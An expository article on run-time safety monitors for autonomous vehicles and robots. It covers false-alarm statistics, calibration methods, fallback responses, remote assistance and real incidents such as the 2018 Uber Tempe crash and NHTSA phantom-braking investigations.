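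Real errors are correlated, because whatever causes a false flag in one frame is usually still there in the next. If a wrongly flagged frame is followed by another one half the time, the 3.6 flagged frames an hour form 1.8 separate runs on average, and a quarter of those runs last at least three frames. The filter then leaves 0.45 false alarms an hour, or about one every two hours. That is a fourfold reduction, compared with a reduction of 100 million times if errors were independent.

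The filter also delays every real alarm. The third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a vehicle at 20 metres a second travels 4 metres in that time. The filter can also miss real hazards. If the monitor flags a real hazard in 90% of frames, and misses are independent, it flags all of the first three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The probability of three flags in a row rises to 87% by the fifth frame. A looser rule that requires any three of five frames would raise the alarm 99% of the time by then.

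The assumption that errors are independent from frame to frame is just as doubtful for misses. If a detector recognises nine people in ten in every frame and never recognises the tenth, the filter causes no extra misses except through the delay, but it also can't help detect the tenth person.

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LSRE*, tested a related filter on a monitor for situations such as a stopped school bus or an approaching emergency vehicle. Their filter has two thresholds, like the fog rule with separate limits for stopping and restarting a truck, so small fluctuations between the thresholds have no effect. In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, the filter cut the false-alarm rate from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%.

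Cheng and colleagues consider the filtered signal stable enough for practical use. But at ten frames a second, 0.98% is about 176 flagged frames in half an hour, or nearly 18 seconds of false alarm. They don't report how many separate alarms these frames formed, or how the filter affected detection.

### Evidence that builds up over an episode

Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 400 independent checks have a 98% chance of producing at least one. Engineers may prefer to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole episode, however often the monitor checks and whenever it stops.

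*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor with such a limit. It checks a barrier certificate, a function *B* that assigns a number to each state of the machine. The number must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of *B*. A robot that starts at *B* = 0.05 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

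When engineers train *B* on data, the third condition may be false from the beginning, or become false when the machine or its surroundings change. The monitor takes as its hypothesis that the condition still holds, and collects evidence against it:

1. Start each episode with evidence *M* = 1.
2. Before each step, choose a stake *λ* of zero or more, using only what has happened so far.
3. After the step, measure the change in *B*, written *δ*, and multiply *M* by 1 + *λδ*.
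4. Raise an alarm if *M* reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the permitted probability of a false alarm in the episode.

With a stake of 5, *M* grows by 10% if *B* rises from 0.10 to 0.12, then shrinks by 5% if *B* falls to 0.11. *M* is like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and bets that *B* will rise. As long as the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes a profit on average. Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 pounds is then at most one in 20. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore limits false alarms to 5% of episodes, even though the monitor checks at every step.

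This limit holds for any stake small enough to keep *M* from going negative, so the designers can choose stakes that help detect problems quickly. Cao and colleagues raise the stake when *B* has recently been rising and bet nothing when it has been falling. They can also vary the threshold over the episode. A "patient" version requires more evidence early on, while an "impatient" one requires less and has a higher limit on false alarms.

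They first tested the monitor on two simple simulated systems with valid certificates, running each system 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. With *α* at 5% and a constant threshold, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% on one system and zero on the other. They then tested two systems with invalid certificates, where the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of starting states on one and 79% on the other. With a simpler monitor that has the same guarantee and raises an alarm when *B* reaches 20 times its starting value, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for only 18% and 24% of starting states.

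A further test used a VLA model controlling a simulated robot arm. The researchers introduced faults, such as rotating the model's commands or pushing the hand, and defined leaving a box-shaped workspace as unsafe. Without the monitor, the arm left the box in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With the monitor stopping the arm whenever it raised an alarm, the arm left in 19. The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault.

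The number of false alarms depends on what counts as one. The guarantee covers alarms raised while the certificate is valid, and an invalid certificate doesn't mean the machine is in danger. On one of the simple systems, an added disturbance made the certificate invalid, and the patient monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none became unsafe. These alarms were correct about the certificate, but a site manager would call them false. In the robot test, the monitor raised alarms in 137 faulty runs, and in at least 54 of them the robot would have stayed inside the box anyway.

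The guarantee doesn't limit misses either. Some faults pushed the arm out of the box within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. To react faster, the researchers used the impatient threshold in the robot test. With *α* set to 10%, their formula then guarantees only that at most 27% of episodes have false alarms. The monitor also needs to know the machine's state. In the robot test it read 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions. A real robot would have to estimate these from its sensors.

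*M* goes back to 1 at the start of each episode, so a limit of 5% per episode still allows an average of five false alarms in 100 episodes. Engineers could keep the chance of any false alarm across all 100 episodes below 5% by dividing that 5% equally among them, but this would raise the threshold from 20 to 2,000 and make the monitor slower to detect real problems.

### Thresholds set on normal runs

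Conformal calibration is a more common way to limit false alarms, and it works with almost any score. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used it for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. They recorded the highest score in each of several normal runs held out from training, then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would exceed it.

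Suppose there are 99 such runs, and engineers want false alarms in at most 5% of new normal runs. They rank the runs by each run's highest score and set the threshold at the 95th score from the bottom. If a new normal run is no different from the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of taking one of the five places above the threshold. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

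With fewer than 19 normal runs, even a threshold at the highest recorded score can't guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. Guaranteeing 0.01%, the rate the haul truck needed for half its alarms to be real, takes at least 9,999 normal runs. When there are few runs, a threshold set without correcting for sample size can also be too low. With 20 runs and a target of 10%, a threshold at the 18th-lowest score leaves 10% of the recorded scores above it, but a new normal run would exceed it 14% of the time. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction and so treats its false-alarm limit as approximate.

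The main assumption is that future runs and calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probabilities. Successive frames in a run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Using only the highest score from each run avoids that problem, but runs can also change over time. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors, new surroundings or different operators can make the real false-alarm rate differ from the guaranteed one. If engineers calibrate a truck's monitor in a wet month, the limit may not hold when the road is dry and dusty.

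Robot researchers often rely on this assumption when it isn't strictly true. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets its threshold on familiar tasks and then applies it to new ones. It describes this as standard practice but acknowledges that the assumption then holds only approximately. Its threshold also varies during the run, so a score that is normal while a robot grasps an object can still raise an alarm while it waits. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the alternative, a constant threshold based on each run's highest score, simple but conservative.

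A threshold set only on normal runs gives no guarantee about missed failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) instead calibrates a robot's threshold on actions that caused spills. This limits the chance of accepting such an action but doesn't limit false alarms. It also requires examples of real failures, which are hard to collect when the failure is hitting a person.

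### When two sensors vote

A second sensor can reduce missed hazards or false alarms, depending on how the machine combines the two sensors. Under an "either" rule, the truck reacts if the camera or the lidar raises an alarm. Under a "both" rule, it reacts only if both do. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe episodes, hazards again occur in one episode in 10,000, and the sensors' errors are independent. The "either" rule then detects 99% of hazards but raises about 199 false alarms per 10,000 episodes. The "both" rule raises only about one false alarm per 10,000 episodes, but it detects 81% of hazards, fewer than a single sensor would.

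| Rule | Hazards detected | False-alarm rate per episode | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Either of two | 99% | 1.99% | 0.5% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.01% | 45% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | 25% |

The "either" rule cuts misses from 10% to 1% but nearly doubles false alarms. The "both" rule makes false alarms 100 times rarer but nearly doubles misses. Adding a third sensor can reduce both compared with a single sensor, but it requires more hardware.

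Like the figures for consecutive frames, these depend heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a shared cause, such as thick dust, the false-alarm rate under the "both" rule rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, and the share of alarms that are real drops from 45% to 7%. Shared misses weaken the "either" rule in the same way. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor can help when the main one breaks, but not when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck.

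A broken sensor also affects the two rules differently. If the lidar stops raising alarms, the "both" rule can never stop the truck, while the "either" rule can still stop it when the camera raises an alarm. If the lidar raises an alarm constantly, the "either" rule keeps the truck at a standstill, while the "both" rule stops it only when the camera also raises an alarm.

The truck could use different rules for different actions, slowing down when either sensor raises an alarm and stopping only when both do. If the sensors' errors were independent, it would slow down in about 2% of safe episodes and stop in 0.01%. For the 18% of hazards that only one sensor detects at first, the lower speed would give the other sensor more time to detect them.

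## What happens after an alarm, and what it costs

After an alarm, a machine can slow down, stop, switch to a simpler controller, try to recover, or call a person. Each response takes time, depends on certain parts of the machine still working, and can create a new hazard.

A machine can trigger an emergency response because it ran out of time to check its path. Baruah, Burns and Griffin (2022), in *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a machine that repeatedly checks its path by running several detectors in turn, with a deadline for each check. If any detector reports a hazard, the machine stops as fast as it safely can. A detector that reports a clear path also gives the probability that it is wrong. The machine multiplies these probabilities and keeps running detectors until the product is low enough. If their errors are independent, two detectors with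 error probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 have a combined error probability of 1 in 10 million. If the deadline passes first, an emergency handler takes over and may stop the machine, even though no detector has found a hazard.

### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down requires working brakes and sensors that are still good enough to steer by. A truck that brakes at 2 metres per second squared takes 2.5 seconds to slow from 10 metres per second to 5. The main new hazard is that drivers behind may not expect a slow vehicle.

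Stopping suits a warehouse robot because everything around it is slow. For illustration, a forklift following the robot at 2 metres a second, with a one-second reaction time and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, can stop in 3 metres. A car on a motorway at 30 metres a second, with the same reaction time and three times the deceleration, needs 105 metres. If fog hides a stationary vehicle until the car is 60 metres away, the car hits it at about 23 metres a second. The warehouse robot also has no passengers, and staff can walk up to it. But it can still block a fire exit or stop with a heavy load raised.

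*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines a remotely driven car that brakes to a stop when it loses its connection. In simulation, there was a non-negligible probability that the vehicle behind would hit the car. The simulation was a plausibility check, so it doesn't provide an accident rate for real roads.

After its fallback manoeuvre, a car reaches what road engineers call a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is only the least risky state available, which may still be unacceptable. They consider a stop in a motorway lane usually unsafe, and a stop on the hard shoulder usually the least risky. In towns, the smaller difference in speed makes either kind of stop less critical. They suggest that a car perhaps shouldn't drive where its fallback would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the driving.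 Their analysis uses brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants and a list of nearly 30 reasons for stopping, so it identifies dangers but doesn't measure them.

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads (Gioino, 2026). According to Caixin Global (2026), a suspected system failure triggered the safety stops, and minor collisions followed, but no one was injured. One passenger told Wang (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*) that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic.

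*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects similar incidents. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance crew. These cases show that a car can endanger people even when it avoids a collision, though we can't tell from a list of publicised failures how often stopping works.

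### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified controller, such as a learned one, with a simpler, verified one. A gate checks the machine's state or the learned controller's proposed actions, and switches to the simpler controller when continuing would be unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the two controllers don't need the same abilities. For example, a haul truck's learned controller might plan a route around obstacles, while the simpler one can only hold the lane and brake.

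The gate, the simpler controller, the brakes and the estimate of the machine's state must all still work. The gate must also switch early enough. If a truck needs 15 metres to stop and is 12 metres from a rock, no braking controller can prevent the collision. Engineers therefore calculate a region of attraction, which is the set of states from which the simpler controller can bring the machine back to safety. The gate must switch before the machine leaves this region.

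A safe region calculated in advance for all conditions needs little computing at run time, but it has to be conservative, which causes unnecessary switches to the backup. Recalculating the region for current conditions makes it less conservative but needs more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) does most of the computation in advance and adjusts the region to the conditions at run time. In its test, the backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The calculation took an average of 0.0281 milliseconds in a control cycle of 50 milliseconds. The slowest calculation took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times the average, and the paper calls for further investigation of the difference.

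With brief switches like these, a false alarm reduces performance for about a second instead of stopping the machine. But switching creates a new hazard, because the simpler controller may be unable to handle the situation or may brake abruptly in front of other traffic.

Another advantage of this design, according to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), is that engineers can retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the safety argument, provided the safety case depends only on the gate and the fallback. But a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for this, according to the paper. Perception is a weak point. If the gate relies on a learned detector that misses a person, that person will not trigger a switch to the fallback.

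### Calling a person

Remote help can work well. In one case described by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car from the traffic lane to the kerb. This help required a working radio link, a usable view of the scene and an available person who understood the problem.

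The link between a car and a remote agent adds a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on answers from seven American companies. Those that gave averages reported one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas. A car at 15 metres a second travels almost 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, and the agent then has to understand the scene and reply. Remote help is therefore better suited to a car that has already stopped than to one about to hit something.

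Most companies' remote agents advise the driving software but don't steer. Tesla also lets its agents drive the car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes during remote driving, one into a metal fence and one into a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour.

Remote agents can also give wrong advice. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The seven companies later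 told the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car had followed it in this case.

Restarting is difficult even when the agent makes no mistake. EU rules allow a fully automated car to leave a minimal risk condition only after the car's own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for how the car should then rejoin traffic. If a faulty car stops in a motorway lane, the operator may have to decide whether to leave it there or move it to the shoulder, knowing that it could swerve into the next lane or lose its connection on the way. The operator may have to decide this suddenly after a long quiet period, which makes errors more likely.

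The number of remote agents matters most when many cars need help at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, but none of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help.

Many of Waymo's cars asked for human help at once during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests caused a backlog. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and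 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after requests began to far exceed their usual number.

Long waits can build up quickly when requests arrive slightly faster than agents can answer them. Suppose ten agents each take 30 seconds per request, so they answer 20 a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Staffing for the average number of alarms therefore fails when a power cut, storm or software fault affects the whole fleet.

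### Whether recovery is still possible

Whether a robot arm can pick up a block it has dropped depends on when the alarm comes and what the robot does next. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by going back to saved moments in simulated runs and trying different responses from the same state.

The researchers tested two VLA models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on tasks such as moving household objects. In 262 of the original 1,562 runs, the robot failed because it ran out of time after 220 steps. The researchers saved the state of the simulator and the robot's model every 8 or 10 steps. They then ran 128,340 new branches from 10,083 of these checkpoints, with small random changes to the arm's movements. To check the method, they replayed 3,000 checkpoints under the original conditions, and every replay reproduced the recorded movements exactly.

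In each branch, the robot's response was either to continue as before or to follow a fixed recovery script. In the script, which takes 20 or 30 steps, the arm freezes, lowers and releases anything it is gripping, and pulls back before the model resumes control. A checkpoint counted as recoverable under a response if, by a cautious estimate, the robot had at least a 50% chance of finishing in the time left. The table shows how many failed runs had at least one such checkpoint.

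| Model and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise in its movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, stronger noise in its movements | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The script more than doubled the recoverable failures in the first row but reduced them in the last two, perhaps because it uses up time and can make the arm release an object it was holding correctly. With both responses available, 34 of the 66 failures in the first row were recoverable. Neither response could have recovered the other 32, however early the alarm, although a better recovery method might have.

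The robot often lost its chance to recover before anything had visibly gone wrong. Among the 14 failures that were recoverable by continuing, the last recoverable checkpoint came at a median of step 44. When the robot later dropped an object, that checkpoint was typically 34 steps before the drop. Every monitor in the study raised more than half of its alarms too late for the robot to recover by continuing. This isn't necessarily the monitors' fault, because alarms at random times would also have been late for about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

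### The break-even false-alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated when it pays to stop the robot after an alarm, reset the scene and start again. They measured all costs in resets and set the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1 resets. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. Stopping a run that would have succeeded costs a reset and a new attempt. The false-alarm rate at which the savings equal the losses is:

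*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *dc*(*L* − *a*)/(*R* + *C*), where *R* = 1 − *c*(*S* − *b*)

*R* is the time the extra reset takes minus the time saved by stopping the successful run early. The table defines the other symbols and gives their values for a monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time.

| Symbol | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of runs that fail if nobody intervenes | 13.7% | 11.4% |
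| *d* | Share of failures that the monitor flags | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| *L* | Average length of those failed runs, in steps | 220 | 220 |
| *a* | Average step at which the monitor flags them | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| *c* | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.00103 | 0.00089 |
| *b* | Average step at which a false alarm comes | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| *S* | Average length those successful runs would have had | 116.0 | 128.9 |
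| *C* | Cost per completed task if nobody intervenes, in resets | 0.297 | 0.255 |
| *F* | Break-even false-alarm rate per successful run | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| | Actual false-alarm rate per successful run | 7.25% | 7.04% |

With OpenVLA-OFT, each correct alarm saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, while each false alarm adds 1.24 resets. In 1,000 runs, the monitor correctly flags about 121 of the 137 failures, saving 11 resets. Nine false alarms among the 863 successful runs would cancel out that saving, but the monitor raises about 63, adding 78 resets. It therefore increases the cost per completed task by 0.0835 resets, or 28%, compared with never intervening (95% confidence interval for the increase: 0.0294 to 0.1392 resets).

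Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would help only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5. The researchers had set the monitors' thresholds to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, already above these limits. On new runs, some monitors exceeded 5%. One modelled on SAFE, the monitor that learns from failed runs, averaged 26.5% with OpenVLA-OFT.

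On the altered tasks, no monitor clearly reduced costs compared with never intervening. A simple timer that stopped OpenVLA-OFT at step 168 added 0.0038 resets per task, far less than the monitor in the table did. Stopping reduced costs in some tests where failures were more common. With a weakened model that failed 34% of the time, the SAFE-style monitor saved up to 0.043 resets per task.

This was hard to predict from standard tests. Across 15 combinations of monitors and test conditions, 61 of 75 results on five common measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors, but none of the 15 combinations showed a lower cost than never intervening. The standard tests were misleading partly because every failure lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted elapsed time could separate failures from successes perfectly.

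The monitor in the table still lost more than it saved when the researchers valued the time taken by a typical successful run at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. But these values cover only time lost in simulated robot-arm tasks. RESCUE doesn't include injury or damage, so its break-even rates don't apply to a truck that might hit someone.

### When an alarm can prevent an injury

Suppose that preventing one accident is worth 10,000 false stops, that a hazard occurs once in 100,000 episodes, and that the monitor catches 90% of hazards. In a million episodes, the monitor prevents nine of ten accidents, which is worth 90,000 false stops. Its benefit therefore outweighs its false stops as long as it raises false alarms in less than about 9% of safe episodes, even though only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real at that rate.

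The break-even rate is *p*/(1 − *p*) × *dV*, where *V* is the number of false stops that preventing one accident is worth. The rate is 0.09% if *V* is 100, 9% if it is 10,000, and 90% if it is 100,000. In the RESCUE example, a correct alarm was worth only 0.07 false alarms. So the same monitor can be far too sensitive for a robot arm but not sensitive enough for a truck.

A monitor that breaks even is no worse than having none, but at the same detection rate, fewer false alarms are always better. The calculation assumes that false stops never cause accidents. If one in 10,000 causes an accident as bad as those the monitor is meant to prevent, such as a rear-end collision, the average false stop costs twice as much and the break-even rate falls to 4.5%.

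Some run-time methods count every broken safety limit equally. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) instead adjusts a machine's caution according to how often violations happen and the cost of each one. In its experiments, this substantially reduced both the number and the cost of violations, with a modest loss of task performance. The designer still has to set the cost of each kind of violation.

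Deciding when a machine should stop is harder when stopping and failing to stop harm different people. A mine that stops its own truck loses production, while a worker may be injured if the truck fails to stop. On public roads, unnecessary stops also harm people other than the operator. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars manually after the San Francisco power cut, and first responders removed at least two of them. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and that one call took 53 minutes to get through. An operator that counts only lost fares and towing bills will underestimate the harm these stops cause.

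### Alarm fatigue and the temptation to turn alarms down

If only one alarm in 102 is real, as in the haul-truck example, a supervisor who dismisses every alarm without looking is right 99% of the time. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, less carefully or not at all after many false alarms, which leads supervisors to miss real hazards. If a monitor detects 99% of hazards but the supervisor properly checks only half of its alarms, the two together catch about 50% of hazards. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus, so that mistake isn't evidence of alarm fatigue.

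Operators also have a reason to make the monitor itself less sensitive. If a machine works 50 episodes a day and one episode in 100,000 contains a hazard, it meets a hazard about once every five and a half years. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, it stops needlessly four or five times a day. Its operator sees these stops every day but may never see an accident that the alarms prevent. The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a one-second braking delay that Uber's engineers had added to reduce false alarms.

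RESCUE measured how strong this incentive can be. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new runs. Raising none was sensible there because a missed failure only wasted time. On a truck, the same procedure would also silence the monitor if the operator counted the cost of needless stops but not of injuries.

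Operators can reduce the burden of alarms without making the monitor less sensitive. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so they need to request help at fewer dark traffic lights. A milder response also makes each false alarm less disruptive. In RESCUE, using the recovery script instead of a full reset cut the monitors' added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the altered tasks the results still didn't show that any monitor was better than never intervening.

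## False braking and missed hazards on public roads

Uber's one-second braking delay, intended to prevent needless emergency manoeuvres, left its test car in Tempe less able to respond to a real person.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed timeline of the car's decisions. The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber later changed the software, so the crash does not show how driverless cars behave in 2026.

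| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
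| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known movement. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

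The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden change in braking. During the one-second delay that followed, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the test driver was supposed to take over, but the car gave her no alert. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. It hit the woman at 39 miles an hour, about 17 metres a second.

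The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. Within Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and the delay added about 20 more. To stop in time, the software had to recognise the danger at least 3.2 seconds before impact, compared with 2.2 seconds without the delay. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Removing the delay alone wouldn't have prevented the crash, because with the same limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have fallen only to between 15 and 16 metres per second. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from the first moment would have reduced it to about 8 metres per second.

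Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever the system was driving. The test driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The company had earlier stopped putting a second person in each test car. The other contributing factors the NTSB cited were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

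One rule in the design erased the system's record of the woman's movements whenever the classifier changed her label. A better classifier might have labeled her correctly throughout. Another rule prevented hard braking when it could only make a crash less severe, not avoid it. After the crash, Uber made changes that help even when the classifier is wrong: it changed both rules, kept Volvo's braking switched on and put a second person back in the car.

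### Complaints about false braking

Most cars that brake by themselves still have a driver, and the public learns about their false alarms mostly from drivers' complaints. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, collects these complaints and can investigate a possible defect. The complaints concern two kinds of system. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road whenever the car is moving and brakes when a collision seems imminent. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, and works only when the driver has switched it on.

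The table compares four American cases. A report of a crash is an allegation until somebody has investigated it.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports of false braking | Reported crashes | Established cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 1,182 to NHTSA, 25,731 from Tesla | None | None |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | None |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | – | Hundreds | 24 | None so far |
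| Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, 2027 | More than 6,000 | 8 | No injuries reported | A radar setting that the software failed to save |

The Tesla investigation ran from February 2022 to 29 June 2026 and covered cruise control and the driver-assistance systems built on it, not emergency braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a typical complaint described a car on a fast road slowing by 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

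The danger of such braking depends on the vehicle behind. If its driver takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by that second. A loss of 15 miles an hour (6.7 metres a second) therefore shrinks the gap by 6.7 metres. That is harmless with a gap of 40 metres, but a driver following 5 metres behind would hit the car. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case because of the low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

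The cause remains uncertain. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla's cars use neural networks to interpret camera images, so a learned component could plausibly be the cause, but NHTSA did not trace the braking to one. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but drivers may also have grown used to the braking or stopped using cruise control.

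Honda's case does concern emergency braking. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* describes how the regulator moved in January 2025 from reviewing complaints to examining vehicles. Two of the three reported crashes involved alleged injuries, and nobody had reported a death. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Its dealers couldn't reproduce the problem and told customers that the braking was normal. A fault is still possible, because a false alarm that depends on a particular shadow, bend or parked car may never occur at a dealership. At that stage, the investigation had not identified any faulty component, machine-learned or otherwise.

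Trucks are a more serious case. NHTSA began investigating Freightliner trucks in 2023, and some early complaints described a truck stopping completely in its lane. Besides the 24 reports of crashes, Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* lists 13 reports of injury and one of a death. *Land Line* is published by an American truck drivers' association whose leaders have argued against treating truck brakes like car brakes, but the figures come from NHTSA. The investigation was still open in November 2026, and the reports alone don't establish that false braking caused the crashes or that a learned component caused the braking.

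Of the four, only the recall by Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, has an established cause. The radar's software fails to save the setting for the radar's position on the truck and goes back to a default too far to the left. The truck may then brake for a slow or stationary object in the left lane as if the object were in its way. Land Line reports that Paccar expects 0.1% of the recalled trucks, or about six, to have the fault. Dealers can correct it with a software update. The lost setting explains the fault without any error in a learned component, so more training data wouldn't help.

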